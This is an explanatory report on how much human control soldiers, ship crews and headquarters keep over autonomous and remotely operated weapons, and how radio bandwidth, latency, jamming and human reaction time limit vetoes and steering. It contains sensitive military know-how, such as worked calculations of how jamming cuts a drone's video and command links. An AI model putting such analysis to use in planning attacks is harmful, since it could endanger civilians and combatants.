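# Human control of autonomous weapons from infantry units to ships and headquarters, and the limits set by communications

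## Levels of command, forms of control and communication links

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles heading for ships and bases. They also use large numbers of drones that a pilot steers by radio, and many weapons that fall between the two. How much control a person keeps over an attack depends on the weapon, the person's place in the chain of command, the time available, and the radio link to the weapon.

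### One attack from three places

Suppose a truck carrying anti-ship missiles is parked at the edge of a coastal village. A joint headquarters several hundred kilometres away directs army, navy and air units, and its commander has permitted attacks on launchers of this kind in this district until dawn. A warship is forty kilometres offshore, within range of the truck's missiles. Ashore, a team is flying a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small drone whose pilot sees through its camera. The ship is to fire a missile at the truck, and the drone is to destroy whatever the missile leaves.

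The pilot has the best view of the truck but knows the least about the wider situation. The pilot may see a man leaning on the cab without knowing that intelligence staff suspect a decoy, or that a friendly patrol will reach the village in an hour. The pilot decides where to fly and whether to go through with the dive, and can break off the attack while the link holds.

In the ship's combat information centre, the room where the crew bring together radar, sonar and radio reports, the truck appears as a symbol at the coordinates the drone team sent. The captain, or an officer holding the captain's authority, decides whether to fire. The captain also decides whether to let the ship's defences shoot automatically in case the truck fires first. The crew can switch those defences off at any time, but they cannot call back the missile because this one carries no radio link.

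Headquarters staff know about the patrol and the suspected decoy, but their picture of the village is half an hour old. The commander can cancel the whole attack, although the order must first pass down through other people.

Suppose a bus now pulls up beside the truck while the missile is in the air. The pilot sees it at once and can turn the drone away, but can't control the missile. The captain authorised the missile and can't stop it. The commander could have forbidden the attack but will hear about the bus only when it is over. Who authorises an attack, who can still stop it and what that person can see are therefore separate questions.

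Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a similar division of decisions in conventional infantry combat. A senior commander sets the rules of engagement, a local commander sends a squad into a building, and each soldier inside may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. They conclude that all of these decisions matter to human control and that each person is answerable for their own part. Who chooses the target also depends on the mission. When a pilot bombs a preplanned fixed target, commanders, lawyers and staff have already chosen it. When aircraft support troops in contact with the enemy, the decision may rest with a controller on the ground.

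### Four kinds of weapon

There is no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Much public discussion uses the American terms in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Those terms may change because in June 2026 the president ordered an update within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

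A remotely operated weapon is one that a person steers and fires from a distance. The directive's glossary does not define the term, and its nearest entry is "remotely operated platform", a craft or vehicle under the active control of someone who is not aboard. The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand. The Department's examples are laser- and wire-guided munitions, but an FPV drone that its pilot flies all the way into a vehicle seems to belong in the same category.

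A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Within that limit, it may find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in during the final approach. Target lock, which keeps a weapon on the target its operator chose even if the communication link drops, is also a semi-autonomous function. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone. Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, though a person largely flew them until the final dive.

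This category depends on intention and procedure as much as on technology. The Department also includes homing missiles that find their target only after launch, provided crews follow procedures that make it likely that nothing else is in the seeker's view when it switches on. A "specific target group" has to be a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, rather than all tanks of a certain model. Just Security raises the case of a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. An operator selected the group, but it no longer exists as a group, and the definition doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for the tanks individually.

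An autonomous weapon needs no such selection, nor does it need to be clever. The think tank CNAS (2015) compared such weapons to the chess computer Deep Blue, which played on its own without being aware of it. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, arguably meets the American definition.

A supervised autonomous weapon also selects and attacks targets on its own, but its operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with such weapons in 2015, all for defending ships, vehicles or bases against attacks that leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015) defines supervision as the ability to monitor and halt the weapon. The Pentagon's 2023 directive includes only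 halting in its definition, though it separately requires feedback on the system's status. The difference matters because an operator who has a stop button but can't see the targets has little basis for deciding when to press it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Many writers sort the same weapons by a person's place in relation to a decision "loop". War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* defines a person as in the loop when the machine does part of a task and then waits for human input. A person is on the loop when the machine can do the whole task but someone watches and can intervene. Out of the loop means that nobody can intervene. "In the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, and "on the loop" roughly matches its supervised one.

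The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" only loosely match the control an operator has. A crew that chooses a ship and fires a homing missile at it is usually counted as in the loop, but may have no control over the missile during its flight. Jeffrey Caton, in a 2015 survey for the U.S. Army War College, treats autonomy as a relationship between operator and system that can change during a mission and differ between parts of one machine. For example, an operator may steer a camera by hand while the aircraft carrying it flies on autopilot. Sellers' labels add to the confusion. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, while the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which is in-the-loop control.

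A worse problem is that the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't specify what the person sees or how long that person has to decide. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of someone who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, firing a weapon each time. That person is in the loop for every shot but has almost no control. A supervisor on the loop who has a clear picture of the situation and two minutes to think may have much more.

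### Echelons, command and control

An echelon is a level of command. In the US Army a squad has about nine soldiers, a platoon thirty or forty, a company somewhat over a hundred, a battalion several hundred and a brigade several thousand, with divisions and corps above. Other armies use different sizes, and units at war are often far below their authorized strength. Commanders at higher echelons have larger staffs, longer-range weapons and more sources of information, but they are further from what they are deciding about. A drone pilot works at about the level of a squad, even when the drones belong to a battalion or a brigade.

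Warships are organised differently from land units. A destroyer has a crew of a few hundred, but one captain answers for all its weapons, and the people who find targets, advise and fire may sit within a few metres of each other. The captain is closer in rank to a battalion commander than to a squad leader but, like a squad leader, works near the people who fire. Above the ship are the task group, which is several ships under one commander, and then the fleet.

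Joint headquarters are the top level of command. The United States has eleven combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a particular task, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants another, for autonomous warfare, in initial operation by October 2027.

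Command means setting aims and limits and delegating authority, while control, in the narrow sense, means directing a particular weapon. The Pentagon's directive similarly distinguishes between the people who authorise the use of a weapon, those who direct its use and those who operate it. A brigade commander can command two hundred drones without controlling any of them. Commanding them takes a few short messages a day, whereas controlling a single drone by hand takes live video and an operator with free hands. When a report describes a weapon as "under the control of" a headquarters, the writer may mean either command or control in the narrow sense.

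### What a link has to do

Soldiers use "bandwidth" to mean the amount of data a link can carry per second, while engineers reserve the word for the width of the radio channel. An order to cancel an attack fits into a very small message. Video needs far more data, and when the link can't carry it, the picture loses detail, becomes jerky or stops. Someone with a low-bandwidth link may therefore be able to give orders without seeing what they concern.

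Latency is the delay between an event and its appearance on the operator's screen, or between an order and its execution. The two delays add up. An operator sees a bus some time after it arrives, and the order to turn away then takes more time to reach the weapon. Radio transmission causes only part of the delay. Cameras, encryption and relay stations each add to it, and people passing a message along often add the most.

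Availability is the share of time in which the link works. This average can badly mislead, because a low-flying drone tends to lose its signal behind trees and buildings just as it descends on the target. If the link works for nineteen minutes out of twenty, the missing minute is likely to come during that descent. Opponents also try to reduce availability through electronic warfare, which means jamming, deceiving or locating radio and navigation signals. A crew may also make the link unavailable by choosing not to transmit, since a transmission can reveal the transmitter's position.

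Links also run in two directions, and one can fail without the other. Many FPV drones use separate radios for video and steering. A pilot who loses the video can still send commands but cannot see where the drone is going, while one who loses the steering link can still watch the video but cannot control the drone.

### Four acts of control

Control can be divided into four acts, which different people may carry out at different times. One is setting limits before launch on the type of target, the area, the end time and the conditions for an attack. Another is choosing the target. Someone also has to authorise the attack, which means permitting the use of force. Someone may also be able to veto it, with an order that stops an attack the weapon would otherwise carry out.

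In the village, the headquarters set the limits, the drone team found the truck, and the captain authorised the missile, but nobody could veto it. The FPV drone's pilot could choose a target, go ahead with the attack and break it off within a few seconds. With an autonomous weapon, by contrast, a person authorises the attack when activating the weapon, before anyone knows which object it will strike.

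| Weapon | What chooses the target | When a person authorises the attack | If the link fails in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | The operator | Up to the last moments | The attack usually fails |
| Semi-autonomous | The operator, though the weapon may find and follow the target | Before launch, or over the link | With a target already locked, the attack can continue |
| Supervised autonomous | The weapon, within limits | On activation | The attack can continue, and nobody can veto it |
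| Autonomous, unsupervised | The weapon, within limits | On activation | Nothing changes |

The table shows that losing the communication link stops a weapon that needs an operator's consent to attack, but not one that attacks unless an operator vetoes it. The word "oversight" tends to obscure this difference. Designers can change the outcomes in the last column, for instance by making a weapon abandon its attack when it loses contact.

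The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, argued in 2014 that human control requires a veto. It asked for a means of rapidly suspending any attack and for full awareness of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre reply that no one has ever been able to call back a thrown rock, and that commanders have seldom had a complete live picture of a target. They argue that a trained operator has effective control even of a missile that cannot be recalled, if the operator understands how it will behave and has enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful.

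This seems right for a missile that flies for a minute toward one chosen ship. It is less persuasive for a weapon that searches an area for an hour, because the operator's information gets older during the search and the weapon may meet things nobody considered. Horowitz and Scharre themselves note that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets. The lack of a veto therefore matters more when the limits set before launch are loose or have to hold for a long time.

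### Kinds of evidence

Calculation can rule out some forms of control. If a video frame can't reach the operator before the weapon strikes, for example, training won't help. But calculation is no guide to whether people use the time they do have. Experiments get closer to that, because researchers can add half a second of delay, keep everything else the same and count the mistakes. However, the participants are often students or volunteers at a simulator, and they are not under fire.

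Field reports, by contrast, describe real conditions, but observers can rarely tell how the weapon was operating. A 2021 UN report described drones of the Turkish Kargu-2 type hunting retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes. An observer on the ground can hardly distinguish a drone that chose its own target from one that kept to a target its operator had locked. Units and companies also have reasons to boast, and Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

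Accident investigators often have recordings and sworn testimony, and can sometimes determine to the second who knew what and when. But they study only attacks that went wrong, so their findings can't give a rate of failure. Policy texts are evidence of what a government requires or permits, not of what crews do. Just Security interprets the American directive as meaning that US forces are not currently authorised to deploy fully autonomous weapons for offence, and adds that the Pentagon has not directly said that it isn't deploying them.

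## How much data and time each form of control needs

Before a weapon flies, engineers can estimate how much data its radio link will carry and how long a picture or an order will take to arrive.

### Shannon's limit

In the late 1940s the American mathematician Claude Shannon found the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data almost without errors:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the channel's capacity in bits per second, and B is its width, or bandwidth, in hertz. S is the power of the wanted signal at the receiver, and N is the power of the noise there. A channel one megahertz wide, in which the signal arrives with 100 times the power of the noise, has a capacity of 1,000,000 × log₂(101), or about 6.7 million bits per second (6.7 Mbit/s). Real radios carry less. Getting close to the limit also adds delay, because the sender has to encode the data in long blocks and the receiver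 has to wait for a whole block before decoding it.

In open space, the received power S falls with the square of the distance, so a signal 100 times stronger than the noise at one kilometre only equals the noise at ten, where the capacity is 1 Mbit/s. Near the ground, hills, trees and reflections make signals weaken faster with distance. If the power falls with the fourth power of the distance, a common rule of thumb, the same link carries only about 14 kilobits per second (kbit/s) at ten kilometres.

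Jamming raises the noise, N, which reduces the amount of data a link can carry. *Communications-Aware NMPC for Multi-Rotor Aerial Relay Networks Under Jamming Interference* (2026) models links between drones this way, adding the jammer's power to the noise. The survey *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025) distinguishes jammers that spread their power over many frequencies from those that concentrate it on a few. Concentrated jamming disrupts a given link more, but the jammer's crew has to know which frequencies the drone uses.

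A drone pilot needs much less data capacity for steering than for video. ETSI's *TS 122 125* (2024), a European standard for civil drones on mobile networks, lists 24 bytes every 40 milliseconds, or about 5 kbit/s, as typical for stick steering, and 2 Mbit/s for basic video. A jammer can disrupt either link by interfering with its receiver, so the jammer's position matters as much as its power.

Suppose a pilot attacks a jammer 5.5 kilometres away with a drone. Pilot, drone and jammer all transmit with equal power, each channel is one megahertz wide, and signals weaken with the square of the distance. When the drone is 500 metres from the jammer, the jamming at the drone is 100 times stronger than the pilot's commands. The command link can still carry about 14 kbit/s, which is enough for steering. The jammer is slightly farther from the pilot than the drone is, so the video reaches the pilot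 a little stronger than the jamming. The video link can then carry about 1.1 Mbit/s, which is too little for the video. The pilot therefore loses the video before the steering, even though the jamming is far weaker at the video receiver than at the drone. Fifty metres from the jammer, the command link's capacity falls to about 120 bits per second and the steering fails too.

These numbers assume perfect coding, so real links fail sooner. Digital links also tend to fail abruptly, because errors increase quickly once the noise exceeds the level they were designed for.

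If ten drones take turns on a channel, each gets at most a tenth of its capacity. The 6.7 Mbit/s channel can carry three streams of basic video, but not a fourth. If the drones transmit at the same time on the same frequency, their signals interfere with one another. *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (2026) lists friendly radios, radars and data links among the sources of such interference, so a unit can lose much of its capacity without any enemy action.

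Better receivers can recover some of the loss. In *Jamming-Resistant AAV Communications*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) built a receiver with two antennas that decoded a signal despite jamming 10,000 times stronger. Each antenna picks up a different mixture of signal and jamming, and the receiver combines the two mixtures to cancel most of the jamming. Shannon's limit still applies to the remaining noise, but putting the jammer's full power into the formula may underestimate the data rate such a receiver can achieve.

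### Fifty kilobits per second

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned for very poor communications links in its CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment). The software was meant to let one person supervise a group of drones working together. According to the programme's web page, *CODE*, the drones would recommend joint actions for the supervisor to approve or reject. The supervisor could also tell the drones to collect more data first, according to a DARPA notice to companies.

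CODE's developers should count on a link of no more than 50 kbit/s back to the human commander, according to Paul Scharre, co-author of the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, who is quoted in Atherton's *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*. Scharre compared this to a 1990s modem and thought it might carry a snapshot about every other second. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), an invitation to two industry meetings, mentions contested radio spectrum but gives no data rate, so the usual figure depends on Scharre's account of the specifications.

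The arithmetic supports his estimate. A small, coarse photograph of, say, 12 kilobytes (96,000 bits) takes 1.9 seconds to send at 50 kbit/s. Video at 2 Mbit/s needs forty times the link's capacity, so one second of video would take forty seconds to arrive. A reasonable size for a veto is 100 bytes, which ETSI gives for a typical order to fly to a new waypoint. If the link toward the drones is as fast as the one back, those 800 bits take 16 milliseconds to send.

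One photograph takes as long to send as 120 vetoes, so the picture a person needs to give an informed order takes much longer to send than the order itself.

Sharing the link slows the pictures further. If eight drones take turns sending photographs over the 50 kbit/s link, the supervisor gets a new picture from each about every 15 seconds. A bus travelling at 36 km/h covers 150 metres in that time.

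Designers can reduce the data by letting the drone interpret its own pictures. Atherton points out that autonomy greatly cuts what a vehicle has to send to its supervisors. A drone that recognises vehicles could send a label and coordinates instead of a photograph, using perhaps 100 bytes. But the supervisor would then be approving the software's identification without seeing the target, and could not tell if the software had mistaken a bus for a truck. Sending a small photograph of the target alone is a compromise, although it may leave out whatever is next to the target.

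Short messages can also get through much heavier jamming. By Shannon's formula, sending 2 Mbit/s of video over a channel one megahertz wide takes a signal three times stronger than the noise. At 50 kbit/s, the noise can be 28 times stronger than the signal. If the operator can take a second to send the 100-byte veto, the noise can in principle be 1,800 times stronger. GPS satellites similarly send their navigation message at only 50 bits per second, and receivers can recover it from a signal about a thousand times weaker than the noise.

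This suggests sending vetoes over a separate channel that is slow but robust. *Anti-Jamming based on Beam-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) assumes a similar channel for messages that coordinate a swarm, but calls the assumption idealistic. At GPS's 50 bits per second, a 100-byte veto would take 16 seconds to send. Designers could shorten the message to a few bytes, but it would still need a code to prove who sent it, or the enemy could send vetoes too.

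### When a veto arrives in time

Suppose a bus pulls up beside the missile truck in the village while a weapon is on its way. A veto can help only if

time before impact > image delay + perception + decision + command delay + weapon's response

The time before impact starts when the bus arrives. Image delay is the time until the bus appears on the operator's screen. Perception is the time the operator takes to notice and recognise the bus, and decision is the time they take to choose to stop, including any call to a superior. Command delay runs from the operator's action until the order reaches the weapon. The weapon's response is the time it needs to turn away or make its warhead safe. A missile without a radio link never receives the order, so the condition fails however long the flight lasts.

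Over a short radio link, the operator accounts for most of the delay in redirecting a drone. *AirSwarm* (2025) measured delays to a small DJI Tello drone hovering ten metres from its Wi-Fi controller. Commands took about 26 milliseconds on average and video about 175, or 0.2 seconds together. If perception takes half a second, the decision one second and the drone's turn half a second (all illustrative values), the total is 2.2 seconds. A drone diving at 90 km/h covers 55 metres in that time, so if a bus arrives when the drone is closer than that, the operator can't turn the drone away in time. Eliminating the radio and video delay would shorten that distance by only five metres.

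A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at a height of about 35,800 kilometres. A signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to travel up to it and back down at the speed of light. The image from the weapon and the operator's order each make this trip once, so propagation alone takes about 0.48 seconds. Confirming that the weapon has received the order takes another 0.24 seconds. The path is slightly longer for ground stations far from the point below the satellite.

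Equipment and ground networks add further delay. Thirtyacre, in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, puts the one-way delay for aircraft flown beyond line of sight at 0.25 to 1.0 seconds, so sending the image to the operator and the order back takes 0.5 to 2 seconds. With the same two seconds for the person and the weapon to respond, a veto takes 2.5 to 4 seconds. In that time the diving drone flies 62 to 100 metres, and a missile travelling at 300 metres per second flies 750 metres to 1.2 kilometres.

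A geostationary link is fast enough for a person to veto many attacks. But it can't meet the ETSI standard for stick steering, which allows 40 milliseconds for a command to arrive. The signal's trip through the satellite alone takes six times as long. The same standard allows one second for waypoint orders, so these can easily go by satellite.

A low data rate can add more delay than the distance to the satellite. Suppose one drone sends 12-kilobyte photographs one after another over CODE's 50 kbit/s. If the bus arrives just after the camera has taken a picture, almost two seconds pass before the next one, which takes about two more seconds to send. With the same person and weapon, the total delay is about 5.9 seconds, or about 19 seconds if eight drones take turns. Sending the veto takes only 16 milliseconds in both cases.

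Designers can also give the operator more time to decide. A drone that circles near its target and waits for approval has no fixed time of impact, so a picture that arrives slowly does less harm. The drone uses up battery or fuel while it waits, and the enemy has longer to shoot it down.

### Low orbits

Satellites in low orbit are much closer. Those of Starlink, the internet network run by the American company SpaceX, fly at roughly 550 kilometres, so an image and the reply to it could in theory cross the distance in about 7 milliseconds. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026), which tested a Starlink terminal on a drone, reports round trips often below 50 milliseconds, about a tenth of the geostationary minimum. The shorter delay saves less than half a second out of at least 2.5 seconds in the veto example, but it makes a much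 larger difference to steering.

The delay varies, however, because low satellites cross the sky quickly and the terminal has to switch between them. *Statistical Characterization and Prediction of E2E Latency over LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) describes a pattern in Starlink's delay that repeats every 15 seconds, with spikes when the connection passes from one satellite to another. An operator's order sent during a spike therefore takes longer than average to arrive.

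The weak point may be the local Wi-Fi link rather than the satellite. In the drone test, a person on the ground reached the Starlink terminal through Wi-Fi on the drone, and that Wi-Fi failed beyond 200 metres. At about 100 metres it delivered around 18 Mbit/s to the user, compared with about 90 Mbit/s close to the drone.

A low orbit does not guarantee fast service either. Iridium's satellites also fly low, but *The Extreme Universe Observatory on a Super-Pressure Balloon II* (2025) reports that commands sent to a scientific balloon over low-rate Iridium links could take several minutes to arrive and could not exceed 256 bytes. A 100-byte veto would have fitted within that limit but might still have arrived minutes late. The balloon also carried a Starlink terminal, which proved critical to the mission.

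Newer low-orbit satellite networks may reduce the delay in controlling armed aircraft. The American manufacturer General Atomics tested a low-orbit control link on an MQ-9A, a large armed drone, and claims in *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* that the link significantly reduces latency. The company gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much more time a crew would have for a veto.

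### Encoding, queues and people

Radio waves cross five kilometres in 17 microseconds, so almost all the delay on a short link comes from equipment and people. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) lists the camera's frame rate and the time to compress and decompress the video among the causes of delay in driving cars remotely.

The most detailed measurements come from civil vehicles and robots. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports that, over a 5G mobile network, about 500 milliseconds passed between an operator's movement and the operator seeing its effect. The camera and the vehicle's mechanism accounted for nearly 400 milliseconds of this, so a faster radio on a similar military vehicle would do little to shorten the delay.

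Better video software can cut delay by tens of milliseconds. *TeleMultiStream* (2026) measured 60 to 66 milliseconds from camera to screen, against 82 for another system on the same computer and network. Most of the improvement between its own hardware encoding modes came from the sending side, where mean encoding time fell from about 20 milliseconds to 4 and the wait before encoding fell from 8 to almost nothing. Reductions of this size help a remote pilot during a dive but matter little to a supervisor who takes a second or more to decide.

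Queues can grow far longer. Suppose a camera produces 2 Mbit/s and jamming reduces the link to 1.8 Mbit/s. After ten seconds, two million bits are waiting and each new frame arrives more than a second late, although the video still looks smooth to the operator. A good system throws away old frames or lowers the picture quality, which limits the delay but loses detail. Orders can get stuck in a queue too. If both directions share one 50 kbit/s channel and a veto has to wait for a photograph to finish, the veto takes almost two seconds instead of 16 milliseconds. Giving short orders priority mostly solves this problem, provided the radio can interrupt a long transmission.

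Passing a warning from person to person can take longer than the time left before impact. Suppose the ship's missile in the village example did have a radio link, and the bus arrives 45 seconds before impact. The drone pilot tells a command post, which tells the joint headquarters, which tells the ship. If each step takes 20 seconds, an illustrative and perhaps optimistic value, the ship hears about the bus after the missile has struck. The pilot could have stopped the missile through a geostationary satellite in about 2.5 seconds. But that would let a drone pilot veto a captain's missile without knowing why the captain fired it. Commanders would have to accept that in advance, since there is no time to discuss it during the attack.

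### The forms of control compared

The table combines ETSI's figures for civil drones with illustrative values, which are marked †. ETSI's figures are requirements for a network under normal conditions, and a jammed military link may meet none of them.

| Form of control | Data to the weapon | Data back to the person | Tolerable delay | Effect of an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 24 bytes every 40 ms | 4 Mbit/s of video if the pilot can't see the drone | 40 ms for commands, 140 ms for video | The pilot loses control; the attack usually fails unless the weapon has a target lock |
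| Target approval | 100 bytes† | One or more 12-kilobyte photographs† | Seconds for a moving target, minutes for a parked one† | Attacks without approval don't begin; approved ones may continue |
| Veto | 100 bytes† | Fresh photographs or video† | Whatever the time before impact leaves after perception, decision and response | The attack goes ahead unless the weapon is built to abandon it |
| Mission orders | Under 10 kilobytes | Status reports of 1,500 bytes | 5 seconds in routine civil use; minutes or hours for many military orders† | The weapon follows its last orders |

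The mission-order figures come from drones that follow a flight plan by themselves while a traffic-management system monitors them. ETSI allows such a drone to go 300 seconds without receiving a message, while a pilot steering by hand sends 7,500 commands in that time. Steering commands use little of the link's capacity, but steering is demanding because the commands must arrive on time and video has to come back.

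For mission orders and target approval, the effect of an outage depends on what commanders allowed beforehand. According to DARPA (2019), aircraft that lost contact with their operators used to go back to their last programmed mission, whereas aircraft with the CODE software were to keep working together toward their objectives and adapt to what they encountered. DARPA (2018) describes tests in Arizona in which aircraft did this without live human direction when communications failed. Continuing a search is a much smaller step than carrying out an attack nobody has approved, so commanders need to specify before launch which of the two is permitted.

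The time condition is also simplified, because it uses one value for each delay and real delays vary. In the *AirSwarm* test, the wireless part of sending a command took from 4 to 66 milliseconds, even with the drone hovering in plain view of its controller. A veto that arrives just in time on average will often be late, so a designer needs a margin for longer delays. Outages complicate the calculation further because they tend to cluster, for example behind a hill or near a jammer, and can affect every drone in a group at once.

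The largest omission is the operator's understanding. The half second allowed for perception is enough only if the operator is looking at the right screen and recognises what is on it. In a coarse photograph, the bus may look like one grey block beside another. An operator who mistakes it for a second military truck would see no reason to send a veto, even with enough time to do so.

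## Experiments on steering by delayed or degraded video

Link calculations give the time when a picture reaches the operator, and researchers have run experiments since the 1940s to test how well a person can steer by it. Chen, Haas and Barnes of the US Army Research Laboratory reviewed this work in *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots* (2007). They expected remote steering to remain important even for machines that could largely run themselves.

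*Human-Robot Interface*, an Army report by Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006), describes many of the early experiments. In 1963 Sheridan and Ferrell found that a delay lengthened remote movements by far more than the delay itself. In a 1993 test of pointing at targets, raising the delay from 8 to 225 milliseconds made movements take 64% longer and more than tripled the errors. Drivers in a 1988 simulator had significantly worse control when the delay was 170 milliseconds. The tolerable delay evidently depends on the task, since people tracking an object in three dimensions in a 2002 experiment coped with delays of up to a second.

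### Over-correction and move-and-wait

Suppose a drone drifts to the left of its target and the pilot pushes the stick to the right. If the total delay is half a second, the pilot sees no response for that long and pushes harder. By the time the correction appears on the screen, the drone has crossed to the other side of the target. The pilot then overcorrects to the left.

A simple model shows when these swings get out of hand. Let x be the drone's sideways error, and suppose the pilot corrects in proportion to the error on the screen, which is τ seconds old:

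dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

The constant k measures how quickly the pilot corrects an error. If kτ is below about 0.37, the error shrinks smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57, the drone swings from side to side by less each time, and above 1.57 the swings grow. With k at 3 per second, a pilot with no delay would remove 95% of an error in one second. The same pilot starts to overshoot at a delay of 0.12 seconds and loses control at 0.52 seconds. Real pilots anticipate and real drones have inertia, so the exact values mean little. The model still shows why a pilot who corrects half as quickly can tolerate twice the delay. In practice, correcting more slowly usually means flying more slowly.

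When the delay exceeds about a second, operators generally give up continuous steering, according to Chen, Haas and colleagues. They make a small movement, wait until the picture shows the result, and then make the next. This "move and wait" strategy prevents over-correction. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* credits the finding to Ferrell, whose experiments in the 1960s also showed that performance worsened in direct proportion to the delay. Each step takes at least as long as the delay, so ten corrections at a one-second delay add at least ten seconds. A ground robot can stand still and a quadcopter can hover while the operator waits, but a drone diving at a vehicle can't pause.

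### Recent tests with a constant delay

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, asked ten volunteers to drive a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, at delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. Driving became slower and less accurate as the delay grew, and the first significant drop in both speed and accuracy came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Scalp electrodes detected a change at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in brain rhythms that other researchers link to mental effort. The volunteers were apparently working harder even at delays too short to make their driving noticeably worse.

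A harder manoeuvre gave a somewhat higher delay threshold. In *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System* (Lim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), 20 licensed drivers made a double lane change between cones in a simulator, five times at each of seven delays from 0 to 900 milliseconds. Their distance from the ideal line barely changed at delays up to 300 milliseconds, but it was about 1.6 times the no-delay value at 500 and about 3.7 times at 900. The paper puts the threshold at 300 milliseconds, although in its pairwise comparisons the distance first differs significantly from the no-delay value at 500.

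The two experiments differed in their results for speed. The robot's drivers slowed down as the delay increased. Lim's drivers slowed down at first, from 5.4 seconds without delay to 6.6 at 300 milliseconds, but then sped up, taking 5.7 seconds at 500 milliseconds and about 5.4 at 900. (The paper's overall average for 900 milliseconds is 3.36 seconds, but this is below the average of every group of drivers and looks like a misprint.) Lim and colleagues think the drivers put arrival ahead of safety. Hitting a simulated cone does no damage, but a drone crew with a failing battery would also have reasons to hurry.

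Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, tested 29 students in simulated city traffic and found no significant difference in completion time, navigation errors or workload between delays of 50 and 150 milliseconds. There were no crashes at 50 milliseconds and three at 150. That difference could easily be chance, but 29 drivers are too few to rule out a real effect, and about one crash in ten drives would matter if it were real.

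Human limitations explain only part of the loss in performance. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) replaced the driver with a lane-keeping program in 180 simulated runs. The share of runs that completed the route fell sharply as video delay rose from 150 to 225 milliseconds. A program doesn't get tired or anxious, so training operators can't fully solve the problem.

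### Varying delay

Those experiments kept each delay constant, which is easier for operators because they can learn the delay and steer early by the right amount. They can't do this when the delay keeps changing. Chen, Haas and colleagues report a suggestion that a short, variable delay may do more harm than a longer, fixed one. In one experiment, people became worse at grasping and placing objects when the standard deviation of the delay exceeded 82 milliseconds. Operators also tend to over-steer and repeat their commands when they can't predict the response. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of remote driving, says effective operation under long and variable latency is nearly impossible.

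Designers can make a varying delay constant by holding back each picture or command until its total delay matches that of the slowest one. In the *AirSwarm* test, where commands took from 4 to 66 milliseconds, this would mean a constant delay of 66 milliseconds instead of an average of 26. That seems worthwhile on a quiet Wi-Fi link, but under jamming the slowest message may take seconds, and the operator would always have to steer by pictures that are seconds old.

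### Frame rate and recognition

A poor link may also deliver fewer pictures per second. The table gives results that Chen, Haas and colleagues collected.

| Pictures per second | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered from 30 to 7.5 | Driving a ground vehicle | No loss found |
| Lowered from 28 to 14 | Tracking | No significant loss |
| 7 or fewer | Tracking | Worse |
| 5 to 6 | Remote operation | Significantly worse, and almost impossible below 3 |
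| 2, 4, 8 and 16 | Driving a ground robot and identifying targets | Slower driving and more effort at 2 and 4; no significant difference in identification |

The last experiment suggests that when fewer pictures arrive, steering fails before target recognition. A parked truck looks much the same in every picture, so recognising it depends more on the detail in one picture than on how many arrive. Low resolution should therefore spoil recognition first, and a pilot could then steer accurately into the wrong vehicle.

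On a link of fixed capacity, a higher frame rate leaves less data for the detail in each picture. CODE's 50 kbit/s, enough for one small photograph about every two seconds, leaves only about 780 bytes per picture at eight pictures per second, the minimum that the ground-robot researchers recommended. Video compression helps by sending mainly what has changed, but hardly enough to provide both good detail and a high frame rate. A few sharp photographs are therefore better for approving a target, and coarse but frequent ones for steering, but an FPV pilot in a dive has to do both with the same video.

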